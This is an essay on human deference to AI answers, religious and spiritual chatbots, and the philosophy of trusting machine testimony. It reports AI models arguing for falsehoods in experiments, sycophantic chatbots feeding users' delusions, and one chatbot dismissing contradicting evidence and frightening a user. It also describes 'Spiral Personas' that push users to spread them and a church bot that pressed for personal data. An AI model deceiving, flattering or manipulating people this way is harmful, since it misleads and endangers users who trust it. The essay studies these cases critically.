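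In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with prerecorded wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. The next three experiments also paid some participants for accuracy. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for "I don't know". The last experiment showed the AI's answer automatically instead of on request.

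| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence rating after each answer, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Confidence rating after each answer, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder of the rules at each question, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Reminder of the rules at each question, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
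| AI answer shown automatically, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Participants with the AI got about a third as many questions right as the other group when they weren't paid for accuracy. If they had used the AI only when they had no idea of the answer, they would have got as many right as the other group, so some must have dropped a correct answer or never tried to recall one.

Payment helped a little. People who were reminded of the payment rules at each question consulted the AI 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3, and got more answers right. But they still got only 16% right, with 76% wrong and 8% declined, and lost an average of 6 cents per question, or 36 cents in all. The paid group without AI lost about 3 cents, and anyone who left every question blank would have lost nothing.

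Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that people set a lower threshold for answering when the AI offers them a fluent reply. People may instead have kept the same threshold and believed the AI, a simpler explanation that also fits the data. In the experiment that measured confidence, AI access raised it from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payment, and from 38 to 74 with payment. Under the payment rule, answering makes sense whenever you think you are more likely right than wrong, so someone who is 74% confident should answer. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by checking whether people with and without AI decline to answer equally often at the same level of confidence.

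Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that, because the advice was usually wrong, people who followed it can't have been sensibly relying on a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know it was unreliable. Several newer models often answered the other questions correctly and failed consistently only on the hardest one, which was about a vehicle in an Italian comedy. Someone whose own chatbot had answered many film questions correctly had a reason to trust this one. The experiments show that people adopt wrong answers and become more confident, but they don't show that people were foolish to do so.

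### An advisor that is always wrong

Jones and colleagues tested whether people learn to distrust a bad advisor after dealing with it repeatedly. They used 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. Participants answered every question on their own, then discussed five of them with an advisor for up to five minutes each and answered those five again. In the first three experiments, the advisor was GPT-4.5, a language model instructed to argue for an assigned answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. Participants knew only that the advisor might not always be correct.

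Over the first four conversations, the advisor established a track record by arguing for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, while others got no feedback.

| Experiment | Feedback | Adopted the advisor's fifth answer: always right before | Right half the time before | Always wrong before |
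|---|---|---|---|---|
| 123 students, a question they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 128 students, a question they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 106 students, a question they had confidently got right | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| 97 students, a question they had confidently got right | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

(The last two rows come from a single experiment that assigned feedback at random, and they leave out students who received only a one-line hint.) Without feedback, students' trust in the advisor did not measurably fall after four wrong answers in a row. With feedback, it fell within minutes. In the first experiment, students who disagreed with the always-wrong advisor adopted its answer 56% of the time in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. The 61% rate in the fifth is weak evidence that trust recovered, because students had been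 unsure about that question and the researchers estimated that 40% of them would have switched by chance.

Even so, it is remarkable that 61% of students took the advisor's answer, because they had seen it make four errors out of four and rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7. When a question has only two possible answers, an advisor who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because you can choose the opposite.

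The groups without feedback had some ability to recognize bad arguments. In their first conversation, when they disagreed with the advisor, they accepted 88% of true answers and only 54% of false ones. But after rejecting a false answer, they were no less likely to follow the advisor later, like a client who thinks a diviner got one reading wrong but still trusts the diviner. Students who recognized that the advisor was unreliable couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or following instructions to mislead them.

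The setting probably encouraged deference. The participants in these three experiments were undergraduates, they earned nothing for accuracy, and everything happened in one session. Marcoccia's results suggest that paying them for accuracy would have made them somewhat more careful.

### Two candidates, a warm tone and a search button

A system could show its uncertainty instead of giving one firm answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (May 2026), Xu, Dahmani and colleagues showed people GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, to questions on which the model had reported low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the model's preferred answer was right, and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong.

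So about two-thirds of the improvement came from adopting answers that the model already had right. The smaller gain, 5.3 points, is hard to interpret. The model's accuracy implies that it got 76 of the 122 test questions wrong, and the gain is about four of those. A modest ability to catch errors could easily go undetected in a sample that small.

Outside experiments, people can check an answer elsewhere. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared beside each question and was right half the time. Participants could use a web search button or any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

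Most people behaved consistently across the six questions, with 82 visiting ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none. The chatbot's accuracy had no detectable effect on whether they checked its answers. People who said they trusted chatbots checked less, but they answered the trust questions after the task, which may have affected their replies.

For half of the participants, the chatbot opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis and emotional words. This warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer, which would raise a 40% chance of agreeing to about 58%. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases overreliance. But the estimated effect on agreement with right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Warmth also had no clear effect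 on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong.

### Five explanations

Jones and colleagues found the best evidence against the idea that people follow AI because they think of it as a superior non-human mind, much as the Athenians thought that Apollo could see into the sealed jugs. Their fourth experiment came closest to testing this. The advisor was either the model GPT-5 or another participant with the same instructions, and participants ended up with the model's answer in 83% of conversations and with the person's in 65%. Participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, and about half of those with a human advisor wrongly guessed that it was an AI. Those people should have deferred more if belief in a superior mind were driving the results, but they adopted the advisor's answer about as often as people who guessed correctly (the two rates were 51% and 47%).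 The evidence is limited because participants guessed after the conversation, so how convincing the advisor had been could have influenced their guess.

There is more evidence that fluent prose persuades people. The model's messages were about four times as long as the human ones, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, while humans used it in 13%. The AI's name alone evidently persuaded few students. In the third experiment, a bare message headed "The LLM Assistant says" won over 17% of students on questions they had confidently got right, while a full conversation won over 42%. The model also succeeded more often when its first message included flattery, though the researchers didn't assign flattery at random.

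But prose can persuade through its arguments as well as its polish. Among students who got no feedback, the model won 81% of its earlier disagreements when it argued for the truth and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. Bare hints produced no such gap, so students were responding to something in the arguments that depended on whether the answer was true. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of similar studies, found that explanations can increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, whereas cited sources tend to reduce reliance on wrong ones. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to check.

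This explanation doesn't fully account for the film experiments, where people followed Step 3.5 Flash even though it was instructed to answer briefly. The difference is probably what people already believed. Few participants knew the color of the turtle in an Italian animated film, whereas the students who received bare hints were on average 95% sure of their own answer. People may therefore need an argument only when the AI's answer contradicts one they already hold.

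People follow AI answers partly because doing so saves effort. This fits the 63 people who never opened a website and the finding that payment made people consult the AI less. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real, with an AI's help and then without it. Help raised their accuracy by 21%, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help was 15.3% lower than at the start, perhaps because they had left the thinking to the AI. Since everyone used the AI, the study can't show whether people who practiced alone would have done better.

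But saving effort can't explain why "I don't know" nearly disappeared, because leaving a blank took less work than asking an AI and typing its answer. Participants may have felt they were there to give answers.

Past accuracy matters when people can see it. When participants got feedback, they accepted GPT-5's final answer 90% of the time after a perfect record, compared with 55% after a mixed one. A good record barely helped human advisors (51% compared with 45%), perhaps because they often explained even correct answers badly. Yet 83% of participants who disagreed with the model in their first conversation adopted its answer, before it had any record with them. They may have trusted it because they had used other chatbots for years, but none of these experiments measured that.

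Marcoccia and colleagues also point out that a chatbot gives one decisive answer, whereas a search might turn up conflicting sources. This explanation is plausible but almost untested. Xu and colleagues compared giving people two candidate answers with giving them no help, rather than with giving them a single answer, and both candidates came from the same model. In Yazan's study, people who consulted a second AI were more accurate, while visiting ordinary websites made no clear difference. But participants chose their own sources, so careful people may have been both more accurate and more likely to consult a second AI.

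The evidence best supports an ordinary explanation for why people follow AI answers. They accept an answer when they have none of their own, give up their own when shown a detailed argument for another, and seldom find out when they were wrong. The idea that people follow AI because they think it is a superior mind has the least support, though that belief could matter more for questions about how to live than for physics puzzles.

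Researchers could separate the explanations by using the film questions again and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Superior non-human mind | Credit the same short answers to an AI, a film critic or another participant | People adopt the AI's answers most |
| Fluent, confident prose | Give the same answer and reasons in polished or clumsy wording | Polished wording wins more people over |
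| Saved effort | Make people wait a minute for the AI's answer, but not to leave a blank | Many more people say "I don't know" |
| Past accuracy | Let people first check 20 AI answers, mostly right for one group and mostly wrong for another | The first group adopts more of the later errors |
| No visible disagreement | Show one answer, two matching answers or two conflicting answers from different systems | Only the conflicting answers bring back "I don't know" |

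### Right answers that people reject

People also reject good advice. In Yazan's study, participants who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were much less likely to accept its answer, even when it was right. When GPT-5 argued for the correct answer in the final conversation, 22% of participants kept their wrong answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe a medical study in which members of the public using leading models identified the relevant condition less often than the models did alone, and no more often than people using their ordinary resources. Some of the gap with the models alone may come from how people described the problem rather than from their rejecting advice.

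When an AI is more accurate than its user, rejecting its advice can lead to more mistakes. On Xu's full set of test questions, GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right and individual people got 43.5%, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 25 percentage points higher. The model was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. A person who overrules the model without knowing which questions those are will usually do worse than one who never overrules it.

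We therefore can't learn much from most of these experiments about how often people are misled in everyday use, because the researchers made the advice wrong half the time or nearly always. On the film questions, people without AI got about 28% right. Copying an AI that was right 80% of the time would have almost tripled their score. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't test whether "I don't know" answers drop as much when the AI is usually right. If they do, people will give more correct answers overall, but they will seldom say "I don't know" when the AI is wrong.

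## Chatbots as gods, gurus and spirits

Some people consult chatbots as gods, teachers or spirits. This covers different practices, though news stories often treat them as one trend. Developers build some chatbots to speak as Krishna or as a famous guru. Writers and scholars ask ordinary chatbots to compose scripture, knowing that they requested it. Other users start with everyday questions and come to believe that a spirit or an awakened machine is answering them.

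These practices differ in who attributes the text to a non-human source. The developer does this for a Krishna app, and the user does it for an awakened chatbot, usually contradicting the company's description of its product. Nobody seriously does it for a made-to-order scripture.

### Answers in Krishna's name

Vikas Sahu, a web developer near New Delhi, runs GitaGPT, a free service on which AI avatars of the god Krishna give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita, a Hindu scripture in which Krishna counsels the warrior Arjuna. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" Sahu asked. He trusts the service because it relies on the word of God, according to ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026).

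A language model could give bad advice even if Krishna couldn't, because it composes new sentences about the user's job or marriage that aren't in the scripture. In Asia Times (2026), Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan of Coventry University cite a Canadian news report that several Gita bots consistently approved of killing if it was the user's *dharma*, or duty. Fenton and Shannahan tried Hindu chatbots too and sometimes got similar answers. Since Krishna urges Arjuna to fight a war in the Gita, a bot could stay close to the text and still give terrible advice to someone with a grudge.

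Some living teachers have put their names on chatbots. The Indian guru Sadhguru offers an app that answers from a database of his teachings, and "Digital Deepak" draws on decades of talks and writings by the self-help author Deepak Chopra. Patheos' *Whence AI Apostle Ron?* (2025) discusses an AI version of a South Carolina megachurch preacher. If one of these bots says something outrageous, the teacher can publicly disown it and followers can hold the teacher responsible, but users of a chatbot that speaks as Krishna can't ask Krishna to correct it.

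Churches also use invented characters. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, a Pentecostal church that began in Nigeria in the 1950s and claims almost nine million members, has a chatbot called "Apostle Stephen". When Fenton asked it for details of congregations in Coventry, it required his name, email address and phone number first. He declined, and it listed seven steps to being born again, led him in a prayer for salvation and asked for his contact details again. Fenton found the bot "a bit pushy for an apostle", and its name did not hide the church's interest in recruiting him.

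Most religious chatbots have no official approval. The main governing body of Sikhism has banned AI depictions of its gurus and scriptures, and the makers of a Sikh bot, KhalsaGPT, say they stopped active work on it because they feared it would give wrong answers on sensitive matters. In 2024 Catholic Answers, an advocacy group in California, launched "Father Justin", an avatar in priestly dress that heard confessions and offered absolution. People complained about its answers, which reportedly included approval of baptism with Gatorade. The group removed the avatar's clerical status, and the chatbot now answers tens of thousands of questions a day as a lay theologian.

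### Objections that better software would not answer

Fenton and Shannahan interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK. A Methodist feared that an AI speaking in God's name would invent a religious text or misapply a real one. Better software could make such errors less likely, but other objections would remain even if every answer were correct. A rabbi said a bot can't hold a dying person's hand, and a Buddhist leader pointed out that a robot can't experience suffering. The Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda accepts that AI may help with information and insight but says it can't transmit spirituality (Anis 2026, *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*).

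Human teachers can also fail people. When a young woman from a Chennai family died in a car crash, a prominent guru told her grieving mother that the death was karma and a chance to connect with her inner nature. The family turned to ChatGPT, which the woman's aunt, Kripa Vaidyanathan, found easier because it "is not judging you". They later found a compassionate guru, but his time is limited. Liz Bucar, a religion scholar at Northeastern University, told the Associated Press that abuse scandals and distrust of institutions lead people to see chatbots as less biased than clergy. Her interpretation, which she had not tested, is close to Boyer's view that people trust an oracle because it has no motive.

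*Generative AI Alignment with Hinduism's Theological Plurality and Sacred Representation* (Das, Kundu and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence on believers' reactions. It draws on interviews with 15 Bangladeshi Hindus aged 25 to 63, several of whom welcomed AI as a way to access scripture. One man said caste rules forbade him to touch certain texts because he was not a Brahmin, so he used AI as a "loophole" to learn what they contained. A woman who had never studied the scriptures asked AI for verses that fitted her problems at the office.

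Participants became uneasy when the software spoke as a god instead of about one. One man used to laugh with friends at fake Krishna quotations, which they called "Instagram Gita". Now AI videos show Krishna saying such lines in a realistic voice, and the man no longer feels able to laugh because "it feels like you are laughing at the deity". Presenting the words as Krishna's protects the video's maker from ridicule, much as crediting words to a spirit protects a medium from blame.

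Another participant objected that *darshan*, the experience of perceiving a deity's presence, comes after years of discipline, so an app that offers Krishna's answers on demand trivializes it and borders on blasphemy. A man who had tried a Gita chatbot found its answers confident but generic. In the scripture, he explained, Krishna knows Arjuna so deeply that he remembers their earlier incarnations. Other participants had seen AI videos in which the goddess Lakshmi threatens years of bad luck to anyone who doesn't share them. Leaflets used to carry the same threat, but they didn't show the goddess saying it.

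A bot that speaks as a deity also necessarily presents one version of a religion that has many. One participant thought AI favored gods in human form over the Hindu idea of a formless ultimate reality. Another asked ChatGPT about Ramthakur, a Bengali saint, and got an answer about the god Rama. Hindus can usually find out which tradition a human guru belongs to and take that into account, but a bot that answers as Krishna doesn't identify the tradition behind its answers.

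The interviews by Das and colleagues show that the same person can welcome an AI that explains the Gita and reject one that impersonates Krishna. They can't show how many Hindus share these objections, because the researchers recruited participants through personal networks, community outreach and Facebook groups in Bangladesh, where Hindus are a minority.

### A sutra chosen from four

*The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) analyzes at length the clearest example of scripture that a chatbot produced on request. In April 2025 Murray Shanahan, a computer scientist, had a conversation of about 13,700 words with ChatGPT o3. It began with cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious. Shanahan invited the model to role-play "the being it wants to become" and to imagine meeting Maitreya, the future Buddha. He then asked it to recite the Xeno Sutra, a message from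 Maitreya that no living human could fully understand.

He generated four versions and kept the one with the most striking imagery and apparent depth. The text's twelve verses combine Buddhist ideas with physics, computing and an Egyptian hieroglyph. In one verse, *śūnyatā*, or emptiness, speaks in four notes, each of which contains the others. Shanahan and colleagues connect this with the Buddhist teaching that nothing exists independently of other things. In another verse, the reader must "choose none, read all" of the books in a library, which they interpret as a description of how developers train a language model. They also searched the internet for 27 of the text's unusual phrases and found no match for 21, so the model had not simply copied an existing poem.

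Shanahan and colleagues draw on Buddhism's history to argue that such a text can have meaning without a human author. A sutra is by definition a teaching of the Buddha, but scholars and practitioners widely accept that many sutras date from long after his death. Tibetan tradition also recognizes "revealed treasures", hidden teachings that special people discover. According to one scripture, the Buddha never spoke a word after his awakening, yet all his listeners understood the teaching as meant for them. Shanahan and colleagues argue that the Xeno Sutra rewards close reading and that a text gains value from the commentary it inspires. They don't claim that the Xeno Sutra is a genuine sutra.

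They anticipate the objection that the meaning comes from the user's prompts, the people who wrote the training data or the readers who interpret the result. They reply that they claim only that readers can find meaning in the text, whatever its origin.

A critic can reply that this makes the claim too easy to satisfy. People also find meaning in a verse chosen by counting squares on the Ram Shalaka grid. Robert Thurman, a scholar of Buddhism, could probably write an interesting commentary on a much weaker poem about emptiness. Shanahan asked for something almost illegible and picked the best of four attempts. Sperber's guru effect suggests that readers who expect depth may take obscurity as a sign of it. Even the verses about AI are less uncanny than they seem, because the conversation had been about AI, as Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge.

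Researchers could partly test this dispute by giving Buddhist scholars the chosen sutra, the three rejected ones, a human imitation and a version assembled from shuffled lines, without saying which is which. If the shuffled version inspired equally rich commentaries, the readers would be supplying most of the meaning. If the chosen sutra inspired much richer ones, the model's wording and line order would matter.

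Even if Shanahan and colleagues are entirely right, their argument would show that the Xeno Sutra has meaning, not that it has authority. A poem can move you without giving you any reason to obey it or believe its account of the universe. In the treasure tradition, only special people can discover texts, so a text's supposed source still matters. The Xeno Sutra has no such claim behind it, and anyone can generate another text like it. Shanahan and colleagues suggest choosing one good example and studying it slowly instead of reading many.

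### Nova, Verya and the Spiral

Shanahan knew throughout that he had asked for a performance. The journalist Sam Kestenbaum has reported for Harper's on Americans who believe they can use ChatGPT to summon real spirits. *An AI Communion of Saints* (Keen, 2026) summarizes his report, which includes a visit to a New Age fair in a Los Angeles airport hotel. The spirits have names such as Nova, Solchi, Avalon and Verya. A man in Mississippi, who has a Reddit board about Verya, says she began speaking to him years before ChatGPT came out.

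The people at the fair believe the spirits were always there, and that a chatbot gives access to them as a Ouija board does. They don't think the machine itself is alive. In their account, the spirit is the source and ChatGPT is the medium. Explaining how language models work would probably not change their minds, just as explaining unconscious muscle movements need not trouble someone who believes that spirits guide the planchette. Kestenbaum thinks the speed is new. Spelling out a message on a spirit board could take all night, whereas ChatGPT produces four paragraphs almost at once.

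Other users think the AI itself has awakened. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025), Adele Lopez looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found people posting texts on behalf of AI characters that claim to be sentient. These characters, which Lopez calls Spiral Personas, promote an ideology about "The Spiral". CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a version of the same essay, calls this ideology quasi-religious. "Parasitic" refers to how the personas get users to do things that benefit them, including awakening more personas.

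A commenter on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* suggests that users may be acting out of misguided altruism rather than under the influence of a parasite. Users who think a persona is a sentient being in a precarious position may see themselves as giving it humanitarian aid. This explanation gives them an understandable motive, but only interviews could show whether they have it.

Someone can paste a post from one of these groups into their own chatbot, which may then continue in the same style. A pasted Spiral text can therefore produce a new voice that seems to belong to the same being, whereas ordinary scripture, such as *A Course in Miracles*, only records what the voice said.

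*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes more alarming cases. One user began by discussing mental health and personal problems and came to believe that the chatbot was omniscient and sacred. Another came to believe that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide and that its employees therefore had to be killed. A third showed a chatbot articles and accounts from acquaintances that contradicted its claims about its own sentience. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger for having discovered something that others had tried to suppress. Unlike the Azande, who had to think of an excuse when their poison oracle gave a wrong answer, this user got the excuse from the chatbot.

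Calling all these users delusional would be wrong. Psychiatrists generally don't count a belief as a delusion if the person's culture or religion shares it, and the people at the Los Angeles fair belong to an established New Age scene. Lopez describes psychosis as "the exception, not the rule" and considers many of the cases rather benign. The Reddit groups make the psychiatrists' rule harder to apply, though, because someone who develops an unusual belief alone with a chatbot can now quickly find others who share it.

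### How a user's idea comes back as another voice

"What ends in AI delusion often begins as something much more ordinary," according to a podcast by KQED, the San Francisco broadcaster. Suppose someone who has been asking a chatbot about grief remarks that its replies seem strangely wise, as if somebody were there. The model may agree, because the ratings that developers use in training tend to favor agreement. A model's tendency to please the user is called *sycophancy*. The model may also elaborate, perhaps by giving the presence a name or a reason for its earlier silence.

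The user didn't write those details and can easily feel that somebody else did. Once they ask a follow-up question that takes the new name for granted, the conversation contains a named being, and the most natural way for the model to continue is to play that being. If the system remembers earlier chats, the name may reappear the next day, and the user may take this as a sign that the being persists. Shanahan and colleagues warn that if people want to believe a godlike being has chosen them as its messenger, a model may convince them.

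An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can produce certainty. A user thinks there is a 10% chance that an awakened being is behind the replies. They assume that such a being would confirm its presence 80% of the time when asked, and that an ordinary program would do so 20% of the time. Each confirmation therefore multiplies the odds by 4. After five confirmations the odds are

(1 / 9) × 4⁵ ≈ 114,

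which is a probability of about 99%.

If an ordinary program would confirm almost any hint, the true ratio is close to 1 and the probability should stay near 10%. The five confirmations also aren't independent, because from the second one on, the model is continuing a text that contains the earlier ones. The user could test this by opening a new conversation, with memory off, and hinting that the replies come from a mere program. If the model confirms that too, its agreement isn't evidence either way. The loop doesn't always start, since some models respond with firm denials that they are conscious.

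### When Claude talks to itself

Mystical ideas can also arise without hints from a user. Anthropic reported that its model Claude 4 drifted into mystical themes unprompted, which its engineers had neither trained for nor predicted, according to Fortune. The drift was especially clear when Anthropic let two copies of the model talk to each other with no set task and no human believer to influence them.

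This may happen partly because each copy tends to agree with the other and build on what it has written. If one makes a slightly spiritual remark, the other develops it, and the theme can grow over many turns. Training data would also influence where the conversation goes. Shanahan and colleagues note that images of mirrors, echoes and fractures often appear when people discuss spiritual matters with language models, and that New Age and occult books are full of the same images. A 2025 Church Times column quotes Claude on the possibility of becoming "a kind of godlike overmind". The columnist argues that some readers will take such language seriously because the same materials that trained Claude have shaped their imaginations.

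None of this shows whether the model has spiritual experiences. It does weaken the argument that one being is speaking to all the users of the Spiral groups because their chatbots all talk about spirals and awakening. Many of those users talk to the same model, or to models trained on similar text, so we should expect their chatbots to produce similar themes. Similar messages would be better evidence of a common spirit if the recipients used no common software and had not read each other's posts.

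### How many users this describes

The case reports show that some people have come to see chatbots as sacred, but not how many. Lopez looked specifically for such accounts, and the delusion study describes conversations that had already gone wrong, so neither can give a rate for ordinary users. If one in every 100,000 users came to regard a chatbot as divine, that would be 5,000 people among 500 million users, enough to fill many Reddit boards even though nearly all users were unaffected.

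Larger figures usually measure something other than treating a chatbot as a god, guru or spirit. OpenAI reports more than 70 million requests about religion a week, according to Berkman Klein Center's *Sacred and/or Synthetic?* (2026), but those could include a student asking when Ramadan begins. Fortune's *AI chatbots are quietly becoming spiritual advisers for millions, data shows* (2026) relies on Pew's figure for emotional support, which could include someone who only asked how to calm down before an exam.

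Fenton and Shannahan say there are no official statistics on how many people turn to chatbots for companionship, advice or spiritual guidance. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) notes that it is also hard to know who might have AI delusions. Companies could let researchers classify a random sample of conversations, with names removed, to measure how often models encourage such beliefs. Researchers would still need to follow the users over time to find out how many adopt these beliefs and come to harm.

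They would also need a comparison group, since some people develop delusions without any help from AI. The man in Mississippi says Verya was speaking to him before he had a chatbot. If people prone to such experiences are drawn to chatbots, delusions and chatbot use will often occur together even if chatbots cause few new cases. There is stronger reason to suspect that a chatbot can make an existing belief worse, because the logs show the chatbot dismissing evidence and adding new reasons for fear.

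### Charisma one person at a time

Morgan Shipley, who holds a chair of spirituality at Michigan State University, draws on Weber's idea of charismatic authority in *The Guru in Your Pocket* (2026) to argue that a single user's relationship with a chatbot can resemble discipleship. A chatbot answers at once, adapts to the person's circumstances and recalls earlier requests. It also gives authoritative-sounding answers to questions that have no objectively correct one, such as what someone's suffering means. Shipley argues that a chatbot may become charismatic "one person at a time" as users come, over time, to see it as a uniquely perceptive guide.

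Shipley admits that AI has no creed, congregation or membership, and that most users don't consider using it a religious experience. But scholars of new religions often study how a movement creates authority and meaning instead of checking it against a list of required features. Shipley also points to a wider shift in Western culture toward spirituality based on personal experience, and people who already look for truth within themselves may not miss having a congregation.

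The comparison can be tested by asking what else usually accompanies a charismatic leader.

| Users | Community | Shared text | Demand for obedience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot users | None | None | Little, since the chatbot tends to agree with the user |
| GitaGPT users | Hinduism, which already existed | The Gita, but each user gets different replies | Advice about duty |
| Visitors to Apostle Stephen | An established church | The Bible | A prayer and repeated requests for contact details |
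| People posting for Spiral Personas | Loose online groups | Posts that users share and can paste into other chatbots | Encouragement to awaken more personas |

Ordinary users have none of the three, and the religious chatbots get theirs from existing religions. The Spiral groups come closest to a new movement. People have also tried to found one deliberately. In 2017 the engineer Anthony Levandowski set out to establish a church devoted to an AI "Godhead" and appointed himself its dean, according to the University of Groningen's *Is AI a Religion?*.

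Obedience is the hardest part of the comparison for Shipley. A charismatic leader in Weber's sense expects followers to obey even when they would rather not. Joseph Smith's revelation, for example, told Oliver Cowdery to stop issuing commandments and sent him on a mission. A chatbot that agrees with whatever its user already wants isn't leading anyone, however wise it seems. Researchers cited by ABC News similarly complain that AI often validates its users instead of asking the challenging questions that spiritual growth requires.

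Some chatbots do change people's minds. The physics students gave up correct answers, but they were following arguments on a question of fact, and we don't know whether a user would give up a job or a marriage because a chatbot said so. Researchers could ask regular users about a minor decision they had nearly made, then randomly assign the chatbot to support or oppose it. If users changed course just as often when the chatbot gave no reasons, Shipley would have good evidence of charisma. If they changed course only when it gave a good argument, the chatbot would be acting more like a persuasive adviser.

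A chatbot's followers also can't be as sure as a prophet's about whom they are following, because the company can replace the model at any time. Smith's followers had to choose a successor after he died, but the company chooses a chatbot's successor, and users may learn of the change only when they log in. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* opens with an offer to archive AI personas for users who recognize that the relationship is unhealthy but still care about the character.

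## When it is reasonable to defer to an AI

People take most of what they know from others, so someone who accepts a chatbot's answer without checking it hasn't necessarily stopped thinking. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists beliefs he held without evidence of his own, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believed that relativity physics is correct, though he had struggled so badly with freshman calculus that he doubted he could ever follow the proof. This is *epistemic dependence*, which means relying on others for beliefs whose grounds you can't check yourself.

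Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe something on an expert's word. A patient who has good reason to think that a doctor has investigated properly also has good reason to believe the diagnosis, even without understanding it. If it were rational to believe only what one had checked, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them could check a smaller share of what was known. Someone who tried to check everything would end up with crude, untested beliefs.

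Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, who split into five groups to examine more than two million pictures and found 47 of the events they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it.

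Relying on someone else's word is not a fault in itself, but it can go wrong. Hardwig points out that a chain of people who take each other's word has to end with someone who has the evidence. He also says a layperson may reject an expert's word if the expert is lying, has a stake in the answer or is giving in to pressure from colleagues. Other experts need to worry less about such motives because they can test the argument.

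These warnings apply to chatbots. When a chatbot tells you that smoking causes lung cancer, the claim traces back to researchers who studied smokers. When it interprets your blood test, perhaps no person has looked at your results, so you need some other reason to think the interpretation is sound. The company that owns the chatbot may also have a stake in the answer, as it would if a hotel paid it for recommendations.

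### Testimony or an instrument reading

A doctor who says you have a fever is giving testimony, whereas a thermometer only gives a reading. *The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) explains that we check whether a thermometer is calibrated, not whether it is honest. With a speaker, we also consider honesty, and we argue, demand reasons and accept retractions. People do most of these things with chatbots too.

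Many philosophers nevertheless deny that a machine can testify. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, identifies three reasons they give: machines do not intend to tell anyone anything, cannot be held responsible as rational agents, and can disappoint us but not betray us. Yet Freiman also reports a personal change of view on affirmative action after talking with ChatGPT, and proposes the separate term "AI-testimony" for statements that a system generates without direct human involvement and that people experience much as they would a person's.

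Whether machine output is called "testimony" has little effect on whether to believe it. Freiman cites the philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated station announcements "fake testimony" but accepts that passengers still have grounds to believe the train times after learning that a machine is speaking.

The lack of accountability is a more serious objection to deferring to an AI. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI Assertion* that an entity can make assertions only if those it deals with can sanction it. Mizrahi (2025) argues in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* that language models can't be epistemic authorities if nobody can hold them accountable. Mizrahi is replying to the philosopher Rico Hauswald, who took up the idea of *artificial epistemic authorities*. On the kind of account Hauswald favors, an authority must be better placed than you to provide reliable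 knowledge, but doesn't need beliefs or a wish to communicate. Some AI systems could meet that standard on some subjects.

Others take positions in between. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine deny that AI systems can be experts and allow them only weak authority in certain contexts, according to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication*. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) reply to a different critic that the comparison of AI with experts was meant to show only that AI could be a source of authority, not that it is an expert. They add that one system might be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

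Hauswald's standard seems the better one for belief. Accountability helps a patient decide what to believe mainly because a doctor who could lose a license has a reason to be careful. If researchers have measured how often a system is right, the patient has more direct evidence of its reliability. Accountability still matters after a mistake, when somebody has to put it right, and the Air Canada case shows that a company can be answerable even if its chatbot isn't. It may also matter within science. Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, notes that philosophers largely agree that scientists who can't check each other's work need to trust one another, and that such trust is possible only between accountable agents.

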